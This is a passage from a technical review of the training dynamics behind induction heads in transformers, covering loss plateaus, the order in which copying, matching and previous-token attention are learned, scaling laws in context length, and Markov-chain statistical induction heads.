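In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that starts with easy ones. Reddy proposes that the item-label task contains an intrinsic curriculum, in which the network first learns an easy partial solution that prepares it for the full one, without anyone arranging the order. The partial solution is to guess among the context's labels, which requires a positive c. Once c is positive, the loss has a slope in m, and later in p, that gradient descent can follow.

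Reddy suggests that something similar may happen on a larger scale in language models. Simple ways of using the context might make more complex ones easier to learn, and a chain of such steps might explain why some abilities appear suddenly. Reddy did not test this hypothesis, and experiments on other tasks show that a simpler solution can also delay the induction head.

The L = N experiment removes the partial solution and the initial slope in c at the same time, so it doesn't show that guessing itself helps. The slope may be what matters. A one-layer model from Nguyen and Reddy (2024), *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, supports this reading. It puts each item and its label into a single token, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. It has only two possible labels and 100 pairs per context, so both labels almost always appear and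 there are no absent labels to rule out.

It still has a small initial slope. Random sampling usually gives a context slightly more of one label than the other, and the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct. This pushes the equivalent of c in the positive direction. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every context to contain exactly 50 of each label, the slope vanished and the starting point became a saddle point. They did about 20 runs at each setting. Far fewer of the balanced runs reached the in-context solution than those with random sampling, and some settled in worse solutions.

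A tiny imbalance in the labels was enough to guide training, though it hardly counts as an easier task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar effect in sequences without separate items and labels. A rough calculation put a saddle point at the plateau, but a more careful one showed two weak statistical biases that both push the network towards an induction head. In all three models, a weak early signal determines the direction of training. Guessing among the context's labels is one possible source of that signal.

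### What the formula leaves out

Reddy's formula assumes that the vectors for different labels overlap equally little, and that the items the query attends to don't affect the output. In finite dimensions, random vectors overlap by varying amounts, and the items add noise. The formula also omits the noise from training on random batches. This omission matters most at L = N, where a small random push near the saddle point can decide which solution the network finds.

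Larger models may also use other mechanisms. The formula describes one previous-token head and one induction head, whereas a large transformer has many heads that could share or duplicate these functions. In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, giving a layer several heads made the jumps in accuracy less distinct, but measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly.

Reddy's third reservation concerns weight tying, in which a language model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into logits. The output layer can then match each token's vector to its token before any training, which could make c positive from the start and remove the need for the slow phase. In the formula, starting with c at 5 and the others at zero gives an initial slope of about −0.03 for m. The drop would come sooner, but p would still grow only after m.

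*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the language models that tie these weights, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B among those that don't. Tying may also help less than the formula implies. Reddy's simplified heads copy a token's content unchanged, whereas a real attention head first multiplies it by learned matrices, and the result need not resemble the original vector. The transformer that Musat and colleagues studied in 2026 has tied output weights, but it also has a trainable matrix just before them. Training still had to adapt that matrix to the induction head's output, so c remained one of the parts that the network had to learn.

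## Proofs about the order in which the parts are learned

Muşat and colleagues derived Reddy's three numbers from the weight matrices of a small transformer and proved the order in which the numbers grow. As in Reddy's formula, copying (c) comes first, matching (m) second and previous-token attention (p) last. The training time required is proportional to N for c and to N² for m and p, where N is the number of item-label pairs in the context.

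### From 28D² weights to 19 numbers

Muşat and colleagues first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, without feed-forward layers, on sequences of eight pairs. When they rewrote its weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions, each matrix had one dominant pattern, and together the patterns made up the induction circuit. They then built a simpler network that could still form this circuit.

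In the simpler network, each token starts as a vector of length 2D, with D entries for its content and D for its position. Each attention layer appends its result to the token's vector instead of adding it, so nothing overlaps. The vector's length grows to 4D after the first layer and 8D after the second. Each layer has a single matrix for its attention scores, and a final matrix turns the last vector into a predicted label. The three matrices have 4D², 16D² and 8D² entries, or 28D² in total.

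The position vectors are random in every sequence. A label's position vector is its item's vector with the two halves swapped, and the query has no position vector. The network can therefore learn the previous-token step, attending from a label to the item with the swapped vector, but it can't memorize a fixed place in the sequence.

The reduction to 19 numbers relies on symmetry. Items and labels come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, so rotating all of them together leaves the training data statistically unchanged. The average gradient must stay the same too. But the rotation also acts on the gradient. If G is the D × D block of the gradient that compares one token's content with another's, a rotation E turns it into EᵀGE. G must equal this rotated version for every E, including reflections, and very few matrices do:

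- Flipping the sign of one coordinate flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column, so those entries must be zero.
- Swapping two coordinates swaps two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal.

Only a multiple of the identity matrix is left, so a single number describes it. A block that compares positions is described by two numbers, one for the identity and one for the swap of halves. A block that mixes content with position must be zero, because flipping the sign of every position vector would flip the sign of the block.

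This leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. All-zero weights have this form, and every update preserves it, so a network that starts at zero stays in this 19-dimensional space. With D = 32, these 19 numbers determine all 28,672 weights.

The proof requires the gradient to be averaged over all possible data. Ordinary training on random batches adds noise, but the weights still showed the predicted pattern. In their later paper, Musat and colleagues extended the argument to a wider class of tasks, including matches on several tokens and chains of lookups. They also found in experiments that weights that started outside the reduced space moved towards it, but they have no proof of this.

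### Three numbers are enough

In runs with 16 pairs, three of the 19 numbers (p, m and c) grew much larger than the rest, and the loss dropped as they rose.

Muşat and colleagues then repeated the training with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero. The loss curve was nearly the same, but the drop came slightly sooner. They show similar comparisons for 8 and 32 pairs. So the induction circuit in this network can form without other attention patterns. That agrees with Reddy's finding that the jump doesn't depend on attention to labels in general, although a network with one head per layer and a single task has little else to learn.

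### The size of each gradient

With only p, m and c left, Muşat and colleagues could write the loss as a formula. If all the input vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the query always matches the last pair, it is

loss = 1 − 2cs/(s + 2N − 1) + c²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²

where

s = exp(m e^p/(e^p + 2N − 2))

The fraction e^p/(e^p + 2N − 2) is the share of attention that the correct label gives to its own item. Multiplying this fraction by m gives the label's score in the second layer. The query then gives the correct label a weight of s/(s + 2N − 1). As in Reddy's formula, one softmax is nested inside another, but the loss here is squared error, so there is no third softmax.

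All three numbers start at zero, so s is 1 and the query attends equally to the 2N tokens before it. The average of those tokens includes the correct label with weight 1/(2N), which makes it a slightly better prediction than zero, so copying it to the output improves the prediction from the start. The formula gives dc/dt = (1 − c)/N, so c passes one half after about 0.7N units of time.

The gradient on m is much smaller because it contains the product of two small factors. First, the first layer is untrained, so the correct label's buffer contains only 1/(2N − 1) of its item, and raising m by 1 raises the label's score by only that much. Second, the label receives only 1/(2N) of the query's attention, and a small rise in score changes that attention by only a small fraction of its current value. As a result, m grows at a rate of about c/(2N²).

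Previous-token attention, p, affects the loss only by strengthening the match, so its gradient is proportional to m. While p is small, it grows at about m times the rate of m. This means p can't catch up with m while m is below 1, which Muşat and colleagues use to prove that m passes one half first. Their short outline of the proof puts p's growth rate below order 1/N² in the last step, but the full proof shows that the rate is at least about 1/(8N²). The theorem's bound on the total time depends on this minimum rate.

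The table gives approximate values from a numerical solution of these equations for 16 pairs. The fifth column is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to its item.

| Gradient-flow time | c | m | p | Attention to the item | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3% | 0.98 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.97 |
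| 600 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.94 |
| 625 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 630 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 78% | below 0.1 |

Muşat and colleagues say that a parameter has emerged when it passes one half, and that the induction head has emerged when all three parameters have. In this example that happens at time 450, when a label still gives its item only 5% of its attention and the loss has barely fallen. The loss drops about 175 time units later, so the theorem's emergence time doesn't mark the drop. The scaling law still holds because both times are of order N².

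The order in which m and p emerge also depends on the threshold. Dividing the equation for p by the equation for m and integrating gives p + (e^p − 1)/(2N − 2) = m²/2. So p is smaller than m as long as m is below 2, but it can overtake m soon afterwards, as it does here just before the drop. With a threshold of 3, p would have emerged first. The theorem clearly shows which part starts to move first, but it is weaker support for the idea that one part is finished before the next begins.

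### A plateau without a saddle point

In the product model, the plateau gets longer as training starts closer to an exact saddle point. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, as in Reddy's, every parameter starts at zero and training still takes a finite time. The first gradient is of order 1/N. Once c has grown, training reaches a near-stationary point where the gradient on m is about 1/(2N²), which is small but never zero. This plateau gets longer as the context gets longer, rather than as the starting values get smaller.

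The drop is sudden because m and p speed up each other's growth. For a long context, p is close to m²/2 during the plateau, and m grows at a rate of about e^p/(2N²). In this approximation, m becomes infinite at time √(2π)N², or about 2.5N². For N = 16 this is 642, close to the drop at about 625 in the table.

Once the labels attend mainly to their items, the gradient on m rises from order 1/N² to order 1/N, so the drop takes about order N time. The plateau grows faster, with the square of the context length, so the same mechanism will look more abrupt on a plot of the whole run when the context is longer.

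Repeated pairs should make the induction circuit form sooner. Muşat and colleagues suggested that the effective context is shorter when the same items cluster in a text. Their later paper supports this by proving that if the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient on the induction circuit is about b times as large.

### What the assumptions leave out

To test the theorem, Muşat and colleagues simulated the network with only the three numbers free to change. The emergence times followed the predicted N² curve. They lowered the threshold for p and m to 0.1 to make the gap between the two easier to see. These runs kept the theorem's assumptions, so they check the algebra but don't show how well the theorem describes a transformer with all its weights free. Whether the N² law holds for language models depends on measurements from real training runs.

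Starting at exactly zero removes the random directions in which real weight matrices begin, and any competition between circuits. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, three different pairs of heads could form the induction circuit. Musat and colleagues found in their later paper that the starting weights determine which pair does, with some sharp boundaries between the outcomes. The outcome was hard to predict because a large starting weight outside a circuit sometimes helped that circuit.

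The theorem also leaves out batch noise and finite steps. Both matter when the useful gradient is as weak as 1/(2N²), since the noise could easily exceed it. Adam rescales its steps, so it might also shorten the plateau considerably.

Perpendicular inputs must have at least 2N dimensions. They rule out accidental matches between similar tokens, which would obscure the already weak signal for m. They also rule out repeated tokens, which are common in ordinary text.

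Assuming that the query always matches the last pair probably makes the plateau longer. An untrained first layer spreads each label's attention over everything before it, so the last label gives its own item the smallest share. With 16 pairs, that share is about 3%, compared with an average of about 15% across all labels, which is higher because the first label has only its own item to attend to. If the query matched a random pair, m would get a considerably stronger gradient at the start, and the waiting time might grow a little more slowly than N².

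Finally, training only three numbers assumes that nothing else reduces the loss in the meantime. This holds on the item-label task with random labels, but not when memorizing some pairs would reduce the loss. In the later paper's experiments with such pairs, the output matrix learned them well before p, m and c had changed much.

### Proofs that train one layer at a time

Earlier proofs avoided the joint equations by training different parts of the network at different times. The most similar one is in *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023). Its sequences imitate the letter pairs in Shakespeare's text, except that a few trigger letters each have one fixed successor, chosen anew for each sequence. The network has to learn the general letter statistics and also look up the triggers' successors earlier in the sequence. A two-layer transformer predicted these successors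 with 95% to 99% accuracy, and a one-layer transformer with about 55%.

Bietti and colleagues froze the token vectors and most other weights at random values and trained only three matrices, one each for copying (c), matching (m) and previous-token attention (p). They proved that one gradient step on each matrix, in that order, is enough to store the right associations, assuming unlimited data and very long vectors. The step on c works because the right successor always appears in the context, while any other letter is no more common than usual, so even a uniform average over the context points towards the right successor.

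Bietti and colleagues also tested the order by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 updates. The output matrix could learn alone, but the two attention matrices learned nothing until it had learned. Matching was easier to learn before previous-token attention than after it, though training both together worked best. Previous-token attention formed much sooner at the first 64 positions than later in the sequence. They think this is because attending to a trigger's first appearance is enough, and first appearances tend to come early.

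Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained the layers in the opposite order, first-layer attention and then second-layer attention. Each of their sequences comes from a new random Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on one earlier token. If that is the current token, the best strategy is to average over the tokens that have followed it in the context. They proved that this training brings the loss close to the best possible value when the sequence is long compared with the number of different tokens.

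The key step in the proof is that the gradient on first-layer attention measures how much information one position carries about another. A token's true predecessor carries the most, so attention to it grows fastest. Here p is learned first, which is consistent with the order c, m, p because Nichani and colleagues fix the output matrix at its correct value and start m at a small positive number. The first-layer gradient is proportional to that number, so p could not begin to grow if m were zero.

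In *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024), each token can depend on several earlier ones, and the network has a feed-forward layer that selects which of them to match on. In their proof, Chen and colleagues train the feed-forward layer first, then the first layer's attention to positions, and last a single number that sets the strength of matching. Before training, copying is already correct and each first-layer head is already biased toward a different position. They say they train in stages mainly for "analytical convenience", and report that training everything at once led to a similar solution.

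These proofs show that gradients can find an induction circuit. This matters because a network might be able to represent a solution that training never reaches. However, the proofs can't show that ordinary training is abrupt. The researcher decides when each stage starts and stops, so the order is an input to the proof. Training in a few large steps also leaves no time for a plateau. Most importantly, freezing the other parts while one trains removes the feedback between them.

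The equations of Muşat and colleagues show how much this feedback matters. Suppose that c and m train normally with 16 pairs, but p stays at zero. The network can still solve the task by making m very large, but the loss takes roughly 9,000 units of time to reach one half, compared with about 625 when all three train together. The loss also falls gradually instead of suddenly, taking about 3,000 units, a third of the whole run, to go from 0.9 to 0.5.

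### Output weights before attention

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, asked whether the order of training is necessary or only convenient. Their task is simpler than induction. A network with one attention head and a linear output layer decides whether a string of any length contains a certain symbol, and it has to learn from the training data which symbol that is.

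A proof shows that neither layer can learn the task while the other is held fixed, whatever the fixed values are. Taking one gradient step on attention and then fully training the output layer also fails for at least one target symbol. Taking one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then training the output layer further succeeds for every symbol. At the start, the output weights contain no information about the target, so nothing makes the gradient on attention point towards it.

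Han and Ghoshdastidar also tested a form of induction in which the first layer already attends to the previous token, so the network only has to learn m and c. Over 50 runs, attention-first training averaged 26% accuracy, while output-first training and ordinary joint training both reached 100%. In joint training, attention barely changed until the output weights had begun to separate the right answer from the others.

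The rule has exceptions. Han and Ghoshdastidar tested four heads with random output weights on a task that requires two symbols to be present. Training attention alone reached 94% accuracy, about as good as the output-first plan. They suggest that some heads had useful output weights by chance. The order may therefore be less strict in large transformers, which have many heads in each layer. They also acknowledge that their phased analysis can't explain everything in joint training, such as the output weights overshooting and then shrinking while attention is still sharpening.

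*Focus and Dilution* analyzes joint gradient flow in a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token of a Markov chain. When all the weights start near zero, the gradient on attention vanishes to leading order, so the token vectors and output weights learn first, until the network predicts each token according to its overall frequency. The network is then near a second saddle point, where only attention can still lower the loss. Attention then grows exponentially, at first towards the most frequent tokens.

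This plateau comes from a true saddle point, unlike the one Muşat and colleagues describe. The difference arises largely because *Focus and Dilution* keeps separate query and key matrices, each growing at a rate proportional to the size of the other, while Muşat and colleagues merge the two into one. If m in their model were instead the product of a query strength and a key strength, both starting at a small value ε, each would grow exponentially at a rate of about 1/(2N²). The plateau would then last for a time of order N² log(1/ε), so its length would depend on both the context length and the starting weights.

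## How long the plateau lasts when attention must find one token

In the network that Muşat and colleagues analyzed, two attention layers each have to pick out one token among many, and the length of the plateau grows as N². A model with only one attention layer isolates the delay caused by a single search. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied such a model in *The emergence of sparse attention* and found that its plateau grows in proportion to context length. They then measured how the plateau's length changes in transformers, including on a task that needs an induction circuit.

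### One relevant token among T

Each input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, all scaled to a length of about 1. The network has to output W\*x, where x is the last vector and W\* is a fixed matrix. The other T − 1 vectors are irrelevant, so the network has to learn both W\* and which position matters.

The simplified attention layer has one trainable score per position instead of queries and keys. It multiplies the softmax-weighted average of the vectors by a trainable matrix W.

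Training starts with equal scores and with W at zero. The irrelevant positions then keep equal scores throughout, and W stays a multiple of W\*, so two numbers describe the whole network. The output weight w measures how much of W\* the network has learned, and has to reach √d. The attention advantage Δa is the relevant position's score minus the score of any other position. The relevant position's share of the attention is

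α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

and gradient flow on the squared error gives

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α)[w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

The first term in each equation comes from the relevant vector. The second comes from the noise that the irrelevant vectors add to the output, and it is small for most of training.

At the start, w is zero, so Δa has no gradient, while w grows at a rate of 1/(√d T). The output weight, which corresponds to c, therefore has to move first, as in the three-parameter models.

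### Solving the equations near the start

While w and Δa are small, α is about (1 + Δa)/T. With T and d large, the equations reduce to

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = λw, where λ = 1/(√d T)

Their solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1, so both soon grow exponentially at rate λ. The loss starts at ½ and follows ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)). It has fallen by a fraction ε after a time of about

(√d T/2) ln(2ε√d T)

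Apart from the logarithm, the plateau's length is proportional to √d times T. The factor T arises because uniform attention gives the relevant vector only 1/T of the weight. The √d arises because a vector of fixed length is spread over d directions, which weakens the gradient on each column of W.

The logarithm comes from the approximation. A softmax multiplies the relevant position's share by e^Δa, which is much more than 1 + Δa once Δa passes 1. Keeping the exponential and dropping the small noise terms gives dw/dt = λe^Δa and dΔa/dt = λwe^Δa. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2, so w becomes infinite at time √(π/2)/λ, or about 1.25√d T. The model of Muşat and colleagues has the same kind of runaway growth.

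The table gives approximate values from a numerical solution of the full equations for T = 512 and d = 64, where √d T is 4,096.

| Gradient-flow time | w | Δa | Attention to the relevant vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 3,650 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 4,600 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 5,050 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6% | 0.50 |
| 5,250 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 15% | 0.45 |
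| 5,300 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 85% | 0.10 |

Most of the drop happens within about 1% of the run. The formula with the logarithm predicts an 80% fall in the loss at about 18,000, more than three times the actual time. Doubling T to 1,024 roughly doubles the wait, to about 10,600, and quadrupling d to 256 has almost the same effect.

After the drop, w overshoots its final value of √d. If the relevant vector gets 85% of the attention, the best w is √d/0.85. As attention sharpens further, w comes back down. This may be why Han and Ghoshdastidar saw output weights overshoot and shrink in their joint training runs.

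The two equations assume unlimited data, weights that start at exactly zero and very small steps. Zucchet and colleagues compared them with training that used random batches of 32 sequences, random starting weights, and T and d both set to 256. The loss, attention and output weight followed the predicted curves closely in five runs.

### Two kinds of repetition

Real text repeats itself, and Zucchet and colleagues added two forms of repetition to the task. In the first, the relevant vector appears B times in each sequence, always at the same positions. Attention that is spread evenly at the start then gives this vector B/T of the total weight, so the plateau's length is proportional to √d T/B, as if the context were B times shorter. Muşat and colleagues later suggested the same effect for clustered items.

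With T fixed at 4,096 and different values of B and d, the simulated plateaus fitted the law

plateau = 1.51 (T/B)^0.99 d^0.49

The exponents are almost exactly the 1 and ½ of the theory. A real logarithm would have raised the first to about 1.1.

The other form repeats a vector across sequences. With probability p, a sequence has one particular vector, the same every time, in the relevant position. The network sees this vector often and quickly learns the right output for it. That raises w in one direction, which gives attention a gradient long before the other directions have been learned. Since the relevant position is the same for every vector, the improved attention helps with all of them. The predicted plateau is proportional to

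√d T/√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

and simulations agreed closely. With d = 64, setting p to 0.1 shortens the plateau by about 17%, and setting it to 0.5 shortens it by about three quarters. As p approaches 1, the dependence on d disappears, because only one direction remains to be learned.

With this second form, the network leaves the plateau sooner, even when the test data contain no repetition, but it then learns the rarer directions more slowly. Varied data give a lower loss after enough training.

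### The law in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues next trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, using Adam. The relevant vector now appeared at a random position, with an extra input entry to mark it, so attention had to depend on content. The loss still had a plateau and a sharp drop, and the number of updates before the drop followed

plateau = 0.76 d^1.29 (T/B)^0.80

Doubling T now multiplies the wait by 1.7 instead of 2, and doubling d multiplies it by 2.4 instead of 1.4.

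The optimizer accounts for much of the change in the exponent for T. In a one-layer, one-head transformer, this exponent was 0.57 with Adam and 1.07 with plain stochastic gradient descent, close to the predicted 1. Adam was also almost 100 times faster on the hardest settings. The exponent for d was far above the predicted ½ with both optimizers, at 1.31 with Adam and 1.44 with gradient descent. So the toy model gets the effect of context length about right for the kind of training it describes, but underestimates the effect of dimension. The task also matters, since fixing the relevant position halved Adam's exponent for T to about 0.3.

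These experiments show that the plateau lengthens with T, but they don't show that searching for the right token causes the delay. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next row of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbors. The plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias to the attention scores that favored the correct three cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Using more rules or more complex ones did not affect the plateau.

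In a second task, sparser attention was not always harder to learn. Each output was the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, meaning whether the subset held an odd or even number of ones. With 16 bits, subsets of about half the bits were the hardest, and very small and very large subsets were easier. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, extra relevant positions always help because they all hold the same vector, but when the positions hold different information, the network has to find each of them.

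The two groups also report different effects of adding heads. Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads consistently helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. Zucchet and colleagues found that more heads slightly lengthened the plateau in their regression task, but they did not retune the learning rate for each network size.

### Associative recall

Associative recall is a version of the item-label task in which items and labels come from the same vocabulary. The pairing changes in every sequence, so the network needs an induction circuit.

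Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this task with Adam. The loss dropped only once, although two attention patterns had to form. Attention from each label to its item and attention from the query to the correct label rose together. All the heads in the third layer did the previous-token step, and all those in the fourth did the matching.

They defined the emergence time as the number of updates needed to reach 5% accuracy, and fitted

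emergence time = 0.55 (vocabulary size)^0.79 (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau last 1.7 times as long, while doubling the number of pairs makes it last 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary has a modest effect because the transformer's residual connections already carry most of a token's content to the output, leaving little for the output weights to learn.

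They attribute the large exponent on pairs to both attention layers, since each has to find its token while the other still does so poorly. The N² theorem uses the same reasoning, as each untrained layer multiplies the gradient on matching by about 1/N.

An exponent of 2.25 is close to the proved 2, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The theorem is about gradient flow, and these runs used Adam, which gave a single search an exponent of only 0.57 to 0.80. Two such searches would be expected to give between 1.1 and 1.6. Two features of the measurement may have pushed the figure up:

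- Zucchet and colleagues chose among three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, because harder settings needed smaller ones. A smaller learning rate means more updates for the same progress, so this stretches the times for long contexts.
- With fewer than 20 pairs, a network that guesses among the labels in its context is already right more than 5% of the time. In short contexts, the threshold can therefore mark this earlier step instead of the induction circuit.

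The experiment shows that the plateau lengthens much faster than linearly with the number of pairs, which a model with a single search would not predict.

Repetition also helped here. The circuit formed up to four times sooner when the query's pair appeared several times in the context, and about twice as soon when two tokens were more common as queries across the training data. Zucchet and colleagues measured both speed-ups on test sequences without repetition. The larger gain from repetition within the context fits the law, in which the number of pairs matters far more than the vocabulary size.

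Too much repetition led to overfitting. If the query's pair appears at least twice and every other pair only once, the network can succeed by naming the most frequent label, without any matching. Training loss still improved faster with more repetition, but accuracy on test sequences without repetition suffered. In some heavily repetitive runs, that accuracy began to recover late in training, probably because a few training sequences still had no repetition and the shortcut failed on them. For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues also distinguish how often a pair recurs from how reliably the same token follows a repeated one.

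### Does the amount of data set the jump?

In all these models, weak gradients cause the plateau. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, in which the previous-token head appears when the network has seen enough data. The paper studies one attention layer that reads L random tokens and must output the previous token at each position.

Their theory is Bayesian and leaves out the course of training. It gives the most probable attention pattern after P training sequences. That pattern depends on a penalty for large weights, which corresponds to weight decay in ordinary training, and a penalty for wrong predictions, which counts for more as P grows.

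With softmax attention, the total loss has two minima, one near even attention and one at previous-token attention. For a single position to outweigh L others, its score has to be about ln L higher. The penalty on the weights rises with the square of that score, and the improvement in prediction is proportional to P/L, so the two balance when P is proportional to L ln²L. Above this threshold, previous-token attention replaces even attention as the better solution. Because the minima are far apart, the change is abrupt, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. For 25 positions and a vocabulary of 5, it happens at about P = 300 sequences. By this scaling, 50 positions would need roughly three times as many.

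For linear attention, which has no softmax, the theory instead predicts that uniform attention over the whole context starts to grow at about 23 sequences and gradually gives way to previous-token attention starting at about 320 sequences.

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, first with Adam and then with a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution if it runs long enough. Both methods gave a jump near 300 sequences with softmax attention and a staged change with linear attention.

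This is good evidence that too little data can prevent a previous-token head from forming, but each point on the curve is the final loss of a separately trained network, whereas a plateau occurs within a single run. Scarce data also can't explain the plateaus in the equations of Zucchet and colleagues or of Muşat and colleagues, which average every gradient over all possible sequences, so that P is in effect infinite from the first step.

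Lavie and colleagues object that a waiting time such as N² cannot show that a change is a true phase transition, since a fast but smooth change would also have a definite waiting time. They are right, and the gradient-flow models do describe smooth changes. The distinction matters for whether the jump can be predicted. Lavie and colleagues conclude that softmax attention gives no warning as the amount of data approaches the threshold. Over training time, however, the weights can give a warning. In the table for T = 512, w has reached 1 by time 3,650, when the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%.

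The Bayesian model also trains the previous-token step directly, with a correct answer at every position. In an induction circuit, that step gets its gradient only through the matching and copying steps, so the threshold could be quite different. Lavie and colleagues say a two-layer network is the natural next case.

A single pretraining loss curve cannot show whether the plateau lasts because the model needs more data or because small gradients slow its learning. Language models rarely see the same text twice in pretraining, so the number of updates and the amount of data rise together. Changing the batch size could separate the two explanations. The circuit should form after a fixed number of tokens if data is the limit, or after a roughly fixed number of updates at the same learning rate if small gradients are.

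## Learning Markov chains: from single-token counts to token-pair counts

Each query in the item-label task has one right answer, but a word in ordinary text can be followed by many different words, and a good prediction gives each of them a probability. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) introduces a task in which the induction circuit has to estimate such probabilities. Before the circuit forms, the network spends a long time using a simpler solution. This solution is exactly defined, so researchers can check how closely the network follows it.

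### A new Markov chain for every sequence

In the Markov chains used here, the next token depends only on the current one, so a k × k table of transition probabilities fully describes a chain with k possible tokens, or states. Edelman and colleagues draw a new random table for every training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely. Most of their experiments use two or three states and sequences of 100 tokens. Remembering tables from earlier sequences doesn't help, so the network has to estimate each new table from the tokens it has read in that sequence.

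The model could follow one of three strategies. The simplest is to give every state the same probability. The unigram solution predicts each state according to how often it has occurred in the context. The bigram solution predicts each state according to how often it has followed the current state in the context.

Suppose the context is 0 1 0 1 1 0. Each state has occurred three times, so the unigram solution gives 1 a probability of 1/2. The current token is 0, and 1 followed both earlier 0s. A raw count would make 1 certain, which is overconfident after two observations. Because all possible rows of the table were equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count, giving (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4.

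The table compares the strategies. The last column gives each strategy's average loss in nats for two states and a very long context.

| Strategy | Probability of 1 after 0 1 0 1 1 0 | Loss in long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Unigram | 1/2 | 0.56 |
| Bigram | 3/4 | 0.48 |

No strategy can go below 0.48, because the chains themselves are random.

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 10,000 fixed chains with 30 states. With few chains, the larger networks memorized the transition tables and spread their attention evenly. The induction pattern appeared only when both the network and the number of chains were large enough. But a single chain was enough if the researchers randomly relabeled its states in each sequence, because the network then couldn't memorize it.

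### Two drops with a plateau between them

Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The loss fell quickly, barely improved for a long time, then fell quickly again to near the best possible value. In one run with three states, the second drop came after roughly 90,000 sequences, or about 1,400 updates.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy shows which strategy the network was closest to at each stage. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The network began at the uniform strategy. During the plateau, its predictions were very close to the unigram solution. At the second drop, they moved from the unigram solution towards the bigram solution.

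The attention patterns changed at the same time. By the end of training, each token in the first layer attended to the one before it, and in the second layer the current token attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of it. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it averages over all the matches instead of copying one. One of their example sequences has fifteen tokens and ends in 2. Of the two earlier 2s, the first was followed by 0 and the second by 1. A head that copied only the latest match would predict 1, and so would the unigram solution, since nine of the fifteen tokens are 1s. A statistical induction head gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

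The first drop needs only copying (c). If the second layer attends evenly to the whole context, its output is an average of the tokens there, which is what the unigram solution requires. The second drop also needs matching (m) and previous-token attention (p). The unigram solution therefore plays the same role here as guessing among the context's labels does in the item-label task.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the three-state experiment with ten random seeds. The two-drop pattern appeared every time, and only the length of the plateau changed. Adding feed-forward layers made the curves noisier but did not remove the stages. With eight states, they had to use sequences of 200 tokens to make the unigram stage visible. In chains with many states, all the states tend to be about equally common, so the unigram solution is hardly better than a uniform guess.

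One-layer transformers reached the unigram solution and stayed there, even when trained for eight times as long. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work showing that a single layer of Mamba, which processes a sequence without attention, can compute the add-one estimate for Markov chains.

Edelman and colleagues also trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. The best strategy is a trigram solution, which looks for earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens in the same order. A network with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. With one head per layer, the network stopped at the bigram stage. They note that Rajaraman and colleagues later reached the full solution with one head per layer by training for long enough. Edelman and colleagues also found that the first-layer heads specialized in networks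 with several heads, with one looking back one token, another two, and so on.

### A minimal model of the two layers

To explain the order of the stages, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a vector v and a matrix W. The entry v_d is the strength with which the first layer looks back d places, where d = 0 means the token itself. The entry of W for two states measures how strongly the second layer matches one with the other. The model gives each possible next token i the score

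score(i) = Σ_t Σ_d v_d W(current token, token d places before position t)

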